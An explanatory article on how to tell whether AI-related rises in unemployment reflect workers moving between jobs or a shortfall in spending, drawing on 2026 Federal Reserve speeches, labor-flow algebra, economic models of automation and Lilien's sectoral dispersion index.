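# Reallocation or demand shortfall: how to read early labor data on AI

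## Two reasons unemployment can rise, and why AI makes them hard to separate

The unemployment rate is the share of the labor force that has no job. The labor force is everyone who has a job or is looking for one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes the U.S. rate every month. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* defines unemployed people as those who have no job, have actively looked for one in the past four weeks and could start work now.

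Economists trace most rises in unemployment to one of two causes. Workers may be moving from shrinking employers to growing ones, which takes time, or households, firms and governments together may be spending too little to keep everyone at work. Artificial intelligence could lead to either, and in 2026 several officials of the Federal Reserve (the Fed), the US central bank, gave speeches on how hard it would be to tell which was happening.

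### The terms, with a small town as the example

*Reallocation* is the movement of jobs and workers from shrinking employers, sectors or occupations to growing ones. For example, a travel agency might close while a nearby hospital is short of receptionists, and one of the travel agents might take four months to get a job there. She is out of work for those months even though spending in the town has not fallen. The official unemployment rate may not include her. If she spends the time on a training course and sends out no applications, the Bureau counts her as outside the labor force, because it does not treat attending a course as an active job search.

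A *demand shortfall* is a state in which total spending is too low to employ everyone who would work at current wages. For example, families in the town worry about their mortgages and stop eating out. The restaurants let waiters go, the waiters buy fewer shoes, and the shoe shop lets someone go too, while no hospital across the road is hiring. The Bureau says it collects the statistics partly because lost purchasing power can lead to other workers losing their jobs in this way.

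*Slack* is unemployment that more spending could remove without raising inflation. The waiters' unemployment is slack because, when diners come back, the restaurants can rehire them at the old wages without raising menu prices. The travel agent's case is less clear. A busier restaurant wouldn't speed up her application at the hospital, but it might offer her a job waiting tables in the meantime, and she might take it.

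*Churn* is hiring and separations beyond what the net change in employment requires. Suppose a café with ten staff loses four over a year and hires five. It needed only one hire to grow from ten to eleven, so the other eight moves, four departures and four hires, are churn. Churn within a single café is only the replacement of staff who leave, but churn measured across a whole economy also includes people who moved from a shrinking employer to a growing one.

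The *natural rate of unemployment* is the rate that remains when total spending is neither too low nor too high. Even when every shop in the town is busy, a few people are between jobs, such as a new graduate or someone who moved there because a spouse found work. No one can observe the natural rate directly. Business Recorder reported in February 2026, when actual unemployment was 4.3%, that Fed officials' median estimate of the long-run rate was 4.2%. Faster reallocation would raise the natural rate, at least for a while, because more people would be between jobs at any moment.

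### Why the cause matters for interest rates

The Fed is legally required to pursue maximum employment and stable prices, and its main tool is the short-term interest rate. Cutting that rate makes borrowing cheaper, so households and firms spend more, and firms hire to meet the extra demand. If the unemployed are waiters and the extra spending goes to restaurants, the cut works about as intended.

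Now suppose the unemployed are translators and bookkeepers, and the employers with vacancies want electricians. Cheaper credit brings in more orders for electrical work but does not produce electricians, so employers bid against one another for the existing ones. Wages and prices rise while the translators are still looking for work. Retraining would help them, as would income support while they search, but legislatures decide on those. The opposite mistake does just as much harm. If a central bank mistakes a demand shortfall for reallocation, it will hold rates up and leave people out of work whom it could have helped. The Fed faced this choice in late 2026, having raised its rate in September with inflation at 3.4% (Saphir, 2026, *Fed's Cook sees AI inflationary push as a top 2027 risk*).

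Fed governor Lisa Cook applied this reasoning to AI on February 24, 2026. In *Opening Remarks for the "AI and Productivity across the Economy" Panel*, Cook (2026) argued that if AI keeps raising productivity, output could grow strongly while workers lose jobs and unemployment rises. In such a boom, "a rise in unemployment may not indicate increased slack." Lower interest rates might then be unable to reduce unemployment without adding to inflation, and the Fed would face a trade-off between its employment and inflation goals. Cook thought education and workforce policies might suit the problem better because they can target the people affected. She calls the process "churn," but she mostly describes reallocation. Earlier that month, in *Economic Outlook*, Cook (2026) had explained that unemployment could rise because AI may destroy jobs before it creates new ones.

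Cook's argument is conditional, and its weak point is the step from "output is growing" to "there is no slack". Suppose AI lets an hour of work produce 4% more in a year when total spending, after inflation, grows by 3%. Output growth of 3% looks like a boom, but employers need about 1% fewer hours of work to produce it. If the people they let go could do the jobs that further spending would create, those people are slack in the ordinary sense and a rate cut would help them. So Cook's conclusion also requires that the displaced workers *not* fit those jobs. That may well be true of many of them, but strong output growth cannot establish it, and she presents it in her speech as a possibility for policymakers to prepare for. She saw early signs of a transition, chiefly weaker demand for coders and higher unemployment among recent graduates, but no sign of one yet in the totals. Her view had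 changed little by late September. *Fed's Cook warns AI's inflationary pressure to continue in the near-term* (Irwin, 2026) reports her saying there was limited evidence of widespread disruption to the labor market from AI.

Cook also discussed the neutral rate of interest, the rate that neither speeds the economy up nor slows it down. She said investment in data centers and chips was adding to demand, so the neutral rate may for now be higher than before the pandemic. It could fall later, once the productivity gains arrive in full, or if AI shifts income toward people who are already well off. The same policy rate can therefore hold back spending in one year but not in another, so the level of the Fed's rate alone isn't enough to tell whether weak spending is behind a rise in unemployment.

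### Barr's three scenarios

A week before Cook's panel, her fellow governor Michael Barr spoke to business economists in New York. His speech, *What Will Artificial Intelligence Mean for the Labor Market and the Economy?* (Barr, 2026), described three possible outcomes.

In the gradual scenario, AI spreads like earlier general-purpose technologies such as electricity or the personal computer, perhaps a bit faster. Some occupations shrink and others appear, slowly enough for the labor market to absorb the reallocation. Unemployment may rise somewhat in the short term because workers' skills do not match the new jobs, but many people retrain, and real wages rise with productivity.

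In the rapid scenario, which Barr called a "jobless boom", AI systems take over a range of professional and service work, robots and autonomous vehicles take over much of manufacturing and transport, and new firms built around AI drive out those that cannot adapt. Layoffs soar, unemployment is widespread in the short run, and over time many people leave the labor force because no employer has a use for their work. Output meanwhile grows faster than ever. This is the hardest of his scenarios to classify. If displaced workers have nowhere to go, "reallocation" is a poor description, because it implies that other employers are adding workers. And if the gains go to a small group of owners who spend little of them, a demand shortfall could accompany the displacement. Barr did not make this argument about demand, but he did say that society would have to rethink the safety net to keep the gains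 from concentrating.

In the stalled scenario, AI improves less than investors expected, because data, electricity or capital run short, or because businesses see no quick returns and lose interest. The risk then moves from the labor market to the financial sector, as it did after the overbuilding of American railroads in the nineteenth century and of fiber-optic networks around 2000. In November, Fed chairman Kevin Warsh warned that disappointing returns could pull down share prices and lead to a slowdown and "a more notable rise in unemployment" (Rugaber 2026, *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact*). That would be a fairly ordinary demand shortfall, caused by AI even though no AI system had taken anyone's job.

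Barr thought the research available in February fitted the gradual scenario best, without ruling out the more extreme ones, and he expected the disruption to be painful but fairly short. He warned that if AI permanently cut demand for many kinds of work, unemployment could be higher even in a healthy economy, and interest rates cannot fix that. But policymakers might find it difficult to tell at the time whether a change was structural (a lasting change in which jobs exist, and so in the natural rate of unemployment) or cyclical (a temporary weakness in spending). He added that some parts of the labor market might change structurally while others did not, in which case the correct diagnosis for the whole country would be a mixture.

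Part of the difficulty is that no one can observe the economy's capacity directly. Warsh (2026) made this one of his principles for policy in an August speech, *In Our Time*, saying that the Fed observes activity and can only infer what is happening on the supply side. Slack is the gap between activity and capacity, so any estimate of slack includes a guess about capacity. AI makes that guess less reliable because it may be changing capacity quickly and by an unknown amount. Inflation is the usual check, because prices are expected to accelerate when slack runs out, but that check may weaken too. Lenzu (2026), an economist at the New York Fed, argues that AI can change how supply and demand disturbances affect prices even when the standard measures of slack stay the same.

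### What one unemployment rate can hide

The rate itself is also a poor guide to causes, and a little algebra makes it plain why. Let *s* be the separation rate, the share of employed people who lose or leave their job in a given month and become unemployed. Let *f* be the job-finding rate, the share of unemployed people who start a job in a given month. Suppose the labor force does not change in size. If *u* is the unemployment rate, then each month a share *s*(1 − *u*) of the labor force enters unemployment and a share *fu* leaves it. The rate stops moving when those flows are equal:

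*s*(1 − *u*) = *fu*, which gives *u* = *s* / (*s* + *f*).

Economists call this the steady-state unemployment rate. The actual rate moves toward it quickly when job finding is fast. With *s* at 1.5% and *f* at 30%, the gap between them closes by 31.5% every month, so more than half of it is gone after two months. Here are four labor markets worked through, each with 100,000 people in the labor force:

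| Separation rate *s* | Job-finding rate *f* | Unemployment rate | People entering unemployment each month | Average time unemployed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.5% | 30% | 4.8% | 1,429 | 3.3 months |
| 2.0% | 40% | 4.8% | 1,905 | 2.5 months |
| 1.8% | 30% | 5.7% | 1,698 | 3.3 months |
| 1.5% | 25% | 5.7% | 1,415 | 4.0 months |

Both markets at 4.8% have the same unemployment rate, but in the one with the higher separation rate, a third more people lose or leave their jobs each month, and they find new ones sooner. Either market at 5.7% could be the top row's 4.8% market a year later. In one, employers have begun to shed more workers, while in the other they shed no more than before but the unemployed take longer to find work. The unemployment rate depends only on the ratio of *s* to *f*, so many different pairs of values produce the same rate.

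A higher *s* is not a reliable sign of reallocation, nor is a lower *f* a reliable sign of a demand shortfall. Recessions often begin with a burst of layoffs, which raises *s*. Liberty Street Economics' *Why Is the Job‑Finding Rate Still Low?* (2014) summarizes research showing that unemployment mostly follows the job-finding rate, except at the onset of recessions. AI could also lower *f* without any layoffs if firms stop hiring juniors for work that software now does. The two rates narrow the question down, but we need other evidence to settle it.

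The formula also lends some support to a remark Barr made about early 2026, when employers were creating few jobs and firing few people. He called the balance "delicate" and thought it especially vulnerable to shocks. Unemployment is 4.8% both in a lively market, with *s* at 2% and *f* at 40%, and in a sluggish one, with *s* at 1% and *f* at 20%. If the separation rate rises by half a percentage point in each, unemployment goes to 5.9% in the lively market and 7.0% in the sluggish one. The same small number of AI layoffs would therefore raise unemployment more where hiring is slow, whatever the reason.

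Some textbooks and teaching sites blur the distinction between the steady-state unemployment rate and the natural rate. EconPort's *Natural Rate of Unemployment*, for instance, derives the natural rate from the job-finding rate *f* and the separation rate *s*. That works only if *s* and *f* are at the values they take when spending is neither too low nor too high. In a deep recession *f* is low, so the formula gives a high steady-state rate, and much of that rate is slack. If unemployment has risen from 4.8% to 5.7%, the formula cannot show whether the natural rate rose with it (no new slack) or stayed where it was (0.9 points of slack), which is what Cook and Barr were asking.

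The formula leaves out people who enter or leave the labor force, and they can change the unemployment rate by themselves. In November 2026, employers cut 6,000 jobs, but unemployment fell to 4.0% because people had stopped looking for work (Rainey, 2026, *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*).

### Where the US numbers come from

Most of the evidence on the United States comes from four official sources. The unemployment rate comes from the household survey (the Current Population Survey), which asks about 60,000 eligible households each month who is working, who is looking for work and who is doing neither. The payroll survey (Current Employment Statistics) collects employment, hours and earnings by industry from about 119,000 businesses and government agencies, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Technical Notes for the CES National Benchmark*. It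 counts jobs, so a person who works for two employers appears twice. The Job Openings and Labor Turnover Survey, or JOLTS, gives monthly totals of vacancies, hires, quits and layoffs. Its separations include people who go straight from one job to the next, so its separation rate is higher than the *s* in the formula. The quarterly job-flow data (Business Employment Dynamics) split the net change in private employment into jobs added at opening and expanding workplaces and jobs lost at closing and shrinking ones.

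## How AI adoption could cause reallocation, a demand shortfall, or both

Economists have described at least five ways AI could raise unemployment. Some begin with workers changing jobs, others begin with people spending less, and several can start with either and lead to the other. They imply different movements in vacancies, output and prices.

### Machines take over tasks, and workers are slow to move

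The standard way to study automation is the task model of the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which production consists of many tasks and firms give each one to workers or machines, whichever costs less. A bookkeeper, for example, might enter invoices, chase late payers and explain the accounts to the owner. AI may take over entering invoices and leave the other two tasks to the bookkeeper.

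*AI Paradox*, a Bank of Canada staff paper (Brault, Yang and Haghighi, 2026), explains how AI affects the demand for labor. In the displacement effect, workers lose tasks to machines. In the productivity effect, production becomes cheaper, so firms sell more and need more people for the tasks that machines cannot do. New technology can also create tasks that people do better than machines, such as checking invoices prepared by software. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this the reinstatement effect.

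In a simple version of the model, workers' total pay equals output multiplied by the value-weighted share of tasks that people do. Suppose output is 100 and that share is 60%, so total pay is 60. AI then takes over a tenth of the human tasks and does them at 30% lower cost, which reduces the human share to 54%. A 30% saving on 6% of all costs lets the economy produce about 2% more with the same resources, so total pay is now 54% of 102, or about 55. For the productivity effect alone to bring pay back to 60, output would have to rise by 11% instead of 2%. If output stayed at 102, new tasks would have to bring the human share back up to almost 59%.

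AI that is only slightly cheaper than workers can be worse for them than AI that is far cheaper, because it takes over their tasks without adding much output. Acemoglu and Restrepo call this "so-so" automation.

In the simplest task model, wages adjust and nobody is unemployed, because a displaced bookkeeper can start a hospital job the next morning. Unemployment appears once finding a job takes time. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (Fofanah, 2026) simulates this with 300 people and 25 firms. People come across vacancies only occasionally, while AI systems "apply" to five firms every period. Firms hire the cheapest adequate applicant, and they dismiss a person when an AI system would save enough over twelve periods to cover the cost of firing.

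With AI priced at 70% of the human wage, unemployment jumped 8.3 percentage points when AI arrived. The gap narrowed to 2.9 points by the middle of the run and was 4.5 points at the end. On average, firms dismissed 21.5 people per run, and 20.2 of them eventually found another job. Unemployment stayed higher mainly because people then had to compete with AI for openings.

The result depended heavily on how much customers responded to lower prices. When a 1% price cut raised sales by 1.5%, AI added 7.2 points to unemployment. When the same cut raised sales by 4%, AI added 0.7 points, because firms expanded enough to employ both AI and people. Fofanah also ran a case in which AI cost the same as a person. Firms dismissed nobody, but unemployment rose by 9.2 points because the job-finding rate fell. Firms had no reason to expand, and AI still filled many of the openings.

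These numbers don't carry over to a real economy. Wages in the simulation are fixed, and roughly 28% of the simulated workforce was out of work before AI entered. Each firm's customers stay equally willing to buy however many people lose their pay, so the simulation can't produce a demand shortfall. It does illustrate how long a period of pure displacement can last.

If this is all that AI does, unemployment rises while people move between jobs and stays higher if too few new tasks appear. Vacancies hold steady or increase because growing employers are looking for staff. Output grows faster than before. Prices fall for whatever AI has made cheaper to produce, while wages and prices may rise where employers are competing for scarce skills.

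### Dismissed workers are also customers

The bookkeeper who loses her job buys less, and some other firm loses the sale. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas (2026), in *The AI Layoff Trap*, ask why firms that can see this coming would automate anyway. In their model, *N* identical firms sell in one industry. Each task costs the wage *w* if a worker does it and *c* if AI does, so automating it saves *s* = *w* − *c*. A dismissed worker replaces a fraction *η* of the lost pay through a new job or benefits. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's goods. Each automated task therefore costs the industry

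*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

in sales. The firm that automates keeps all of *s*, but because the firms share the market equally, it bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the lost sales.

With their illustrative values and a wage of $100 per task, AI does the task for $30 and the firm saves $70. The worker recovers $30 of the lost $100 and would have spent half of the remaining $70 in the industry, so the industry's sales fall by $35. With ten firms, the one that automated loses $3.50 of that and the other nine lose $31.50 between them.

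Firms don't automate everything because each further task is harder to automate. Automating a share *α* of its tasks costs a firm *kα*²/2 for every task it started with. A firm acting alone then chooses *α* = (*s* − *ℓ*/*N*)/*k*, but the firms' combined profit would be highest at (*s* − *ℓ*)/*k*. If *k* is $100, each of the ten firms automates 66.5% of its tasks, when 35% would be best for them as a group. Relative to no automation, profit rises by about $1.20 per original task at the higher rate and by about $6.10 at the lower one. A firm would not gain by holding back alone, because it would lose the same sales to its rivals' layoffs either way. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas conclude that, of the policies they consider, only a tax on each automated task would fully correct the excess automation. In this example the tax would be $31.50 per task.

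This result leans on an assumption about owners, who in the basic model spend none of their profits on the industry's goods. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas relax it in an extension. If owners spend a given share of profits, part of the $70 saving comes back as sales. Ignoring the cost of handing tasks over, the example works out as follows for each automated task:

| Share of profits that owners spend | Sales lost from the dismissed worker | Owners' spending out of the $70 saving | Change in total sales, after profits adjust |
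| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | $35 | $0 | −$35 |
| 25% | $35 | $17.50 | −$23 |
| 50% | $35 | $35 | $0 |
| 75% | $35 | $52.50 | +$70 |

The last column accounts for how lower sales reduce profits and therefore owners' spending, and how higher sales increase both. Sales fall only if owners spend less than *ℓ*/*s* of their profits, which is half in this case. Cheaper AI lowers that threshold, which would be 35% if AI were free.

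The threshold of half comes from an example that covers one industry. It is higher for a whole economy because workers spend the rest of their pay elsewhere. Chen (2026), in *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand*, assumes that workers spend 85 cents of each dollar of pay, and reports estimates of 30 to 40 cents for income from capital. With those figures, the dismissed worker in the $100 task cuts spending by $59.50, and owners who spend 35 cents per dollar add $24.50. Others would have to spend $35 more to make up the difference.

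Investment could fill the gap. Owners add to total spending if they put their savings into a second factory or lend them to a firm that builds one, and so does the AI supplier if it spends the $30 it received. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model leaves out investment. In practice, the savings cause a shortfall only if too few firms want to invest them at current interest rates and the central bank does not, or cannot, cut rates far enough to change that. Modeling a single industry could also bias the result in either direction. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this choice conservative because in reality layoffs in one industry reduce spending in all of them, but owners' spending and lower prices also reach other industries.

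The model also cannot produce a demand shortfall in the usual sense. Its firms always make the same amount of goods, and the price falls until customers buy them all, so weak spending reduces prices and profits but causes no further layoffs. The unemployed are the people AI replaced, and more spending would not get them rehired. A universal basic income raises spending in the model, but firms automate exactly as much as before. For lost sales to cause layoffs, prices would have to fall slowly, so that firms with fewer customers cut staff instead of prices. That is realistic, but the model does not include it.

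When prices adjust slowly, unemployment rises first among workers at firms that use AI, then among workers at restaurants and shops that don't. Vacancies fall in both groups of firms. The economy can produce more than before, but output falls short of what it could be, and weak sales hold prices down. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas suggest watching profits, because a technology that cuts costs would normally raise them. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be hard to explain without a loss of customers.

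### Losses in one industry can leave another without customers

Restaurants that lose bookkeepers as customers might gain others, such as people who now pay less for accounting. In *Macroeconomic Implications of COVID-19*, Guerrieri, Lorenzoni and colleagues (2022) used a model of lockdowns to work out when such gains are too small to offset the losses. In the model, industry A (say, hotels and restaurants) closes for one period and then reopens, while industry B (say, accounting or manufacturing) can operate as usual. Workers cannot switch industries, wages cannot fall, and the central bank keeps its interest rate fixed.

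When A closes, some people spend more on B instead, while others save their money until A reopens, which lowers spending on B. The elasticity of substitution between the industries, *ε*, measures how readily people switch to B, and the intertemporal elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how readily they postpone spending. If families pool their income, so that A's workers share what B's workers earn, spending on B falls only when *σ* is greater than *ε*.

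The condition is easier to meet when A's workers are on their own. Let *φ* be the share of all workers who are in A, and let *μ* be the share of people who cannot borrow. For *ε* above 1, the fraction of B's workers who keep their jobs is

(1 − *μφ*)(1 − *φ*)^((*σ* − *ε*)/(*ε* − 1)),

or all of them if the formula gives more than 1. Suppose A employs 20% of workers and half of people cannot borrow. If *σ* equals *ε*, the second factor is 1 and the first is 0.9, so 10% of B's workers lose their jobs even though nothing has happened to B's ability to produce. If people switch more readily, with *ε* at 2 and *σ* at 1, the second factor is 1.25. The product is above 1, and B stays at full employment.

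Guerrieri and colleagues restate this in terms economists can try to measure. B runs short of customers if A's workers cut their spending by more for each dollar of income they lose than other people increase their spending on B for each dollar they stop spending on A. In their model, this shortfall cannot happen with only one industry, because each dollar of lost income comes with a dollar's worth of lost goods, and people cut their spending by at most the income they lose.

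AI makes bookkeeping cheaper, whereas a lockdown makes services unavailable. The income that bookkeepers used to earn goes to owners, AI suppliers and customers, while in a lockdown the income vanishes along with the output. People also have no reason to save by postponing purchases until the human bookkeepers return. The restaurants would then face a shortage of customers only if the people who gained from AI spent a good deal less of their gains than the bookkeepers spent of their pay. The outcome in the layoff trap also depends on how much of their gains owners spend.

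Other parts of the analysis apply better to AI. People with no savings and no credit have to cut their spending immediately when they lose their jobs, whatever the cause. Guerrieri and colleagues also find that a demand shortage becomes unambiguously more likely when the affected firms buy inputs from other firms. A company that closes its accounts department also stops ordering lunches for it and may give up a floor of its building. If the caterer then shuts, its staff lose their income as well, and the losses spread to other businesses.

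The paper's policy results also apply to AI. In its basic case, extra government spending raises output by exactly the amount spent, without the usual further rounds of spending, because the money goes to B's workers and not to A's, who would have spent more of it. In the AI version, a general stimulus might get the waiters rehired while leaving most of the bookkeepers out of work. Payments to people who lost their jobs work better because they insure those people and keep the restaurants busy. Replacing only part of the lost income is enough to restore full employment in B.

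A demand shortfall would show up as falling vacancies in industries that have adopted little AI and should be hiring the displaced workers. Unemployment would rise in both high- and low-adoption industries. Output would fall below what the economy could produce, and prices would weaken at restaurants and caterers as well as for services that AI performs.

### Productivity rises before spending does

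A shortfall can occur even if owners and workers spend their income in the same way. Suppose people spend $100 a month in total, and a new technology raises output per hour by 2%. If firms are slow to change their prices, they sell the same quantity as before and need about 2% fewer hours to make it, so they cut hours or staff. Once prices have fallen by 2%, the same $100 buys about 2% more goods, and the hours come back.

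*Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle* (Gali 1996, published in the *American Economic Review* in 1999) found that employment fell after technology improved and stayed lower for some time. To separate technology from other influences on output, Gali assumed that only changes in technology can alter output per hour in the long run. He showed that a model with slow-moving prices could explain the fall in employment.

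Basu, Fernald and Kimball (2004), in *Are Technology Improvements Contractionary?*, reached the same conclusion by a different method. Economists often measure technology as the growth in output that growth in labor and capital cannot explain. That measure is misleading over short periods because people work harder and machines run longer when business is good, which looks like better technology. They corrected for this distortion industry by industry, using changes in hours per worker to estimate unrecorded changes in effort and machine use. They also adjusted for market power and economies of scale. Their corrected series varied about half as much as the usual one.

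When technology improved on this measure, hours fell within the year, then rose after a lag of up to two years. Output hardly changed at first and grew strongly later. Business investment fell sharply at first, but household spending, especially on durable goods and housing, rose immediately. The version that Kimball, Fernald and Basu (2006) published under the same title reports the same pattern.

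Other economists disputed both the finding and its explanation. Lawrence Christiano, Martin Eichenbaum and Robert Vigfusson kept Gali's assumption about the long run but used the level of hours per person instead of its growth rate, and found that hours rose after technology improved. Fernald replied that their version shows an even stronger fall in hours than Gali's once it allows for the slowdown in productivity growth in the early 1970s and its recovery in the mid-1990s. Gali's assumption is itself questionable, because a change in capital taxes or a lasting shift between industries could also permanently alter output per hour. Basu and colleagues do not need that assumption, so their agreement with Gali is considerable support for his finding. The evidence favors an initial fall in hours.

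It is less clear that the fall reflects a demand shortfall. Wen, in a comment on *Technology, Employment, and the Business Cycle*, argued that standard theory without slow-moving prices can also explain lower employment after a permanent improvement. In that case people choose to work less, and there is no slack. Basu and colleagues prefer the slow-price explanation, citing Marchetti and Nucci, who found in data on Italian firms that better technology reduced the use of labor and other inputs only at firms that rarely changed their prices. But they also list other explanations, including reallocation. If technology improves fastest when workers have to move between industries, hours would fall because of that movement. So a forecaster could not tell which diagnosis is right from even a well-established dip in hours after a productivity gain.

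A central bank can in principle prevent the dip. Better technology pushes prices down, which lets the bank cut interest rates until spending matches the new capacity. Basu and colleagues doubt that this happens in time, because central banks recognize a technology improvement only after a long lag, as the Fed did in the 1990s. AI also differs from the historical pattern because it was raising business investment in 2026, as Cook noted, while business investment was weak in their results.

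If only this channel operates, employment dips for a year or two while output per hour jumps. Vacancies fall fairly broadly, output grows little at first, and inflation drops. The Fed was still worried about inflation in late 2026, so if AI was lowering inflation this way, something else was outweighing the effect.

### An investment boom that ends

AI can also support demand before it has much effect on productivity. Firms that build data centers hire electricians and order cooling equipment, and the electricians spend their wages. This spending adds to growth only in years when it rises, though it continues to employ people when it stays flat.

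If investment in AI is 2% of GDP and grows by a quarter each year, it adds half a percentage point to annual GDP growth. If companies then keep their spending flat, that contribution falls to zero, even though spending is at a record high. If they instead halve their spending, GDP loses a full percentage point, before counting any reduced spending by electricians and other workers who lose income. The domestic loss would be somewhat smaller to the extent that the equipment was imported.

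Disappointing returns could set off an AI bust, as Warsh warned, and so could the shortages in Barr's stalled scenario. The closest recent precedent, the 2001 recession after the dot-com boom, was fairly mild. US consumer spending fell by 0.3% and GDP still grew by 0.2%, according to a table in Chen's paper. An AI bust could do more damage, depending on how large the investment had become and how much of it companies had financed with debt.

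Chen models a financial crisis that begins when AI succeeds. The model centers on the labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits. This share falls as firms replace workers and rises as new tasks appear. It falls faster when sales are lower than firms expected, because firms under pressure automate more. Lower pay then reduces sales again. Depending on how quickly AI improves and new tasks arrive, the labor share may hold steady, settle at a lower level or collapse.

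Chen calls the exercise a stress test, not a forecast, and models three main scenarios. If AI capability grows by 5% a year, the labor share declines slowly, much as it has in the past. At 20% a year, with no government response, consumer spending is 5% to 12% lower over ten years, compared with a 5% fall in the recession of 2007 to 2009. At 40% a year, spending is 15% to 30% lower. Chen also ran the model 2,000 times with randomly drawn parameters. In the typical run, new tasks absorbed the displaced workers, but about 14% of runs ended with a demand shortfall of more than 30%.

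Several of the assumptions push toward a crisis:

- The formula for consumption forces the shares that people spend out of wages and out of capital income to add up to one. With 85 cents for wages, that leaves 15 cents for capital income, about half or less of the 30 to 40 cents in the estimates Chen reports. If the labor share falls by ten points, consumption drops by 7% of output on Chen's figures and by 5% if owners spend 35 cents.
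- The feedback from weak sales to faster automation is a calibrated number, and AI's effect on the labor share is much milder without it.
- The 14% is a share of model runs, so it depends on the ranges from which Chen drew the parameters. It is not the probability of a crisis.

The paper also has a mathematical problem. Chen derives a threshold for the growth of AI capability above which the labor share collapses. With the paper's own calibrated values, that threshold is about 44% a year, but the extreme scenario, which Chen describes as explosive, assumes only 40%. The simulations may still be informative about direction, but the paper does not establish how fast AI would have to improve to cause a collapse.

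Chen's argument about credit is more persuasive because it has fewer steps. Under the formula, a reliable borrower whose income is one and a half times the required debt payments has about a 2% chance of default a year. A permanent 20% loss of income raises that to about 18%, and a permanent 30% loss raises it to about 40%. High earners account for about half or more of US consumer spending and hold large mortgages, and many of them do work that AI can do. Chen adds that individual defaults become a wider crisis only if the income losses last, hit many borrowers together, and leave them unable to refinance.

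An investment bust would first appear as layoffs and fewer vacancies in construction, equipment and technology companies, followed by lower output and inflation. AI use could keep growing throughout, because the data centers would already be built. In the crisis that Chen models, output may hold up or even rise while consumer spending falls, and vacancies fall first in occupations that AI can do, because not hiring is easier than dismissing people.

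### Both at once, and one after the other

Reallocation and demand shortfall can both be correct diagnoses because they describe different groups of unemployed people. In the numerical example for Guerrieri and colleagues' model, 20 of every 100 workers are out of work because their industry has closed. Another 8, from industry B, are out of work because the workers from the closed industry have stopped spending. Since neither diagnosis covers all 28, a forecaster would want to know how many workers are in each group. More spending on B would bring back the 8 but not the 20.

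Reallocation can also turn into a shortfall after a delay. A dismissed bookkeeper with severance pay may spend normally for some months and cut back only when it runs out. If many people lose their jobs around the same time, restaurants would lose sales only later, and data from the first few months would show only reallocation. The end of an investment boom could cause a shortfall more suddenly. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas point to data centers and energy projects as places where displaced workers might find better-paid jobs. If a former bookkeeper retrains for one of those projects and the company then cancels it, she is unemployed again, this time for lack of demand.

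A demand shortfall can also cause reallocation. In Chen's model, weak sales push firms to automate, and Basu and colleagues mention the idea that recessions lead firms to reorganize and drive the least productive ones out of business. Suppose a restaurant lays off its waiters in a slump and installs ordering screens while business is slow. At first, the waiters are out of work because demand is weak, and a rate cut would help them get rehired. By the end of the slump, the customers may be back but the jobs gone, so the same rate cut might fail.

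For the same reason, a policy aimed at one problem can ease the other. In the layoff-trap model, retraining raises *η*, the fraction of lost pay that dismissed workers recover, which reduces the sales that other firms lose. If a course gets a travel agent into the hospital job in two months instead of four, the restaurants lose her spending for two fewer months.

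## Measuring how unevenly employment grows across sectors and occupations

One indicator of reallocation is the gap between sectors' employment growth rates. If AI moves work from one part of the economy to another, some sectors should shrink while others grow, widening the gap. Economists have argued over this indicator since the early 1980s, mainly because a general fall in spending does not shrink all sectors equally and so can also widen the gap.

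### Lilien's index

The economist David Lilien proposed the standard version in a 1982 article, *Sectoral Shifts and Cyclical Unemployment*. His dispersion index is the standard deviation of the sectors' employment growth rates around the growth rate of total employment. Each sector counts in proportion to its share of jobs:

*σ* = √[ Σ (*E*ᵢ/*E*)(*g*ᵢ − *g*)² ]

Here *E*ᵢ is employment in sector *i* and *E* is total employment, while *g*ᵢ and *g* are their growth rates.

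In a hypothetical town, offices employ 80 of every 100 workers and hospitals employ the other 20. Over a year the offices shrink by 1% and the hospitals grow by 4%, so total employment does not change. The index is √(0.8 × 1² + 0.2 × 4²) = √4, or 2 percentage points. If both sectors had shrunk by 5%, the index would be zero, although many more people would have lost their jobs.

Lilien computed the index each year for 11 broad sectors of the postwar US economy and found that unemployment was high when dispersion was high. His equation included unexpected growth in the money supply to allow for changes in demand. Abraham and Katz (1986), in *Cyclical Unemployment*, re-estimated that equation for 1949 to 1980 and got nearly the same results. The index averaged 2.5 points, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points. A one-standard-deviation rise went with unemployment about 0.7 points higher in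 the same year, with a further, smaller effect the year after.

Lilien concluded that shifts in demand between sectors caused half or more of the cyclical variation in unemployment. If he was right, lower interest rates could have done little to reduce much of the unemployment in postwar recessions.

### How a slump can look like reallocation

Abraham and Katz pointed out that the index reliably measures reallocation only if all sectors have the same trend growth and cyclical sensitivity. To see why, suppose an economy has two sectors of equal size, and in a normal year employment grows by 2% in services and doesn't grow in manufacturing. For each point that output growth falls below its trend, employment growth falls by 0.5 points in services and by 2 points in manufacturing.

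Let *x* be output growth minus its trend. Services then grow by 2 + 0.5*x* and manufacturing by 2*x*. With two equal sectors, the index is half the gap between their growth rates:

*σ* = ½ |2 + 0.5*x* − 2*x*| = |1 − 0.75*x*|

The table adds the change in unemployment, assuming that each point of output growth below trend raises the unemployment rate by half a point.

| Year | *x* | Services | Manufacturing | Total employment | Index | Change in unemployment |
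| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normal | 0 | +2% | 0% | +1% | 1.0 | 0 |
| Slump | −2 | +1% | −4% | −1.5% | 2.5 | +1 point |
| Boom | +2 | +3% | +4% | +3.5% | 0.5 | −1 point |

The index more than doubles in the slump and halves in the boom, just as it would if sectoral shifts were causing the unemployment. But each sector's trend and sensitivity stay the same in all three years, and only total output changes.

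The result depends on which sector is more cyclical. If services were the sensitive sector, the index would be 2.5 in the boom and 0.5 in the slump. So Abraham and Katz estimated trends and sensitivities for Lilien's 11 sectors. Slow-growing sectors tended to be more cyclical, with a correlation of about −0.52 between trend growth and sensitivity. They also explained that the same pattern could arise if firms find it cheaper to fire than to hire. Employment then drops quickly in slumps and recovers slowly, so dispersion is higher on the way down even if all sectors have the same trend.

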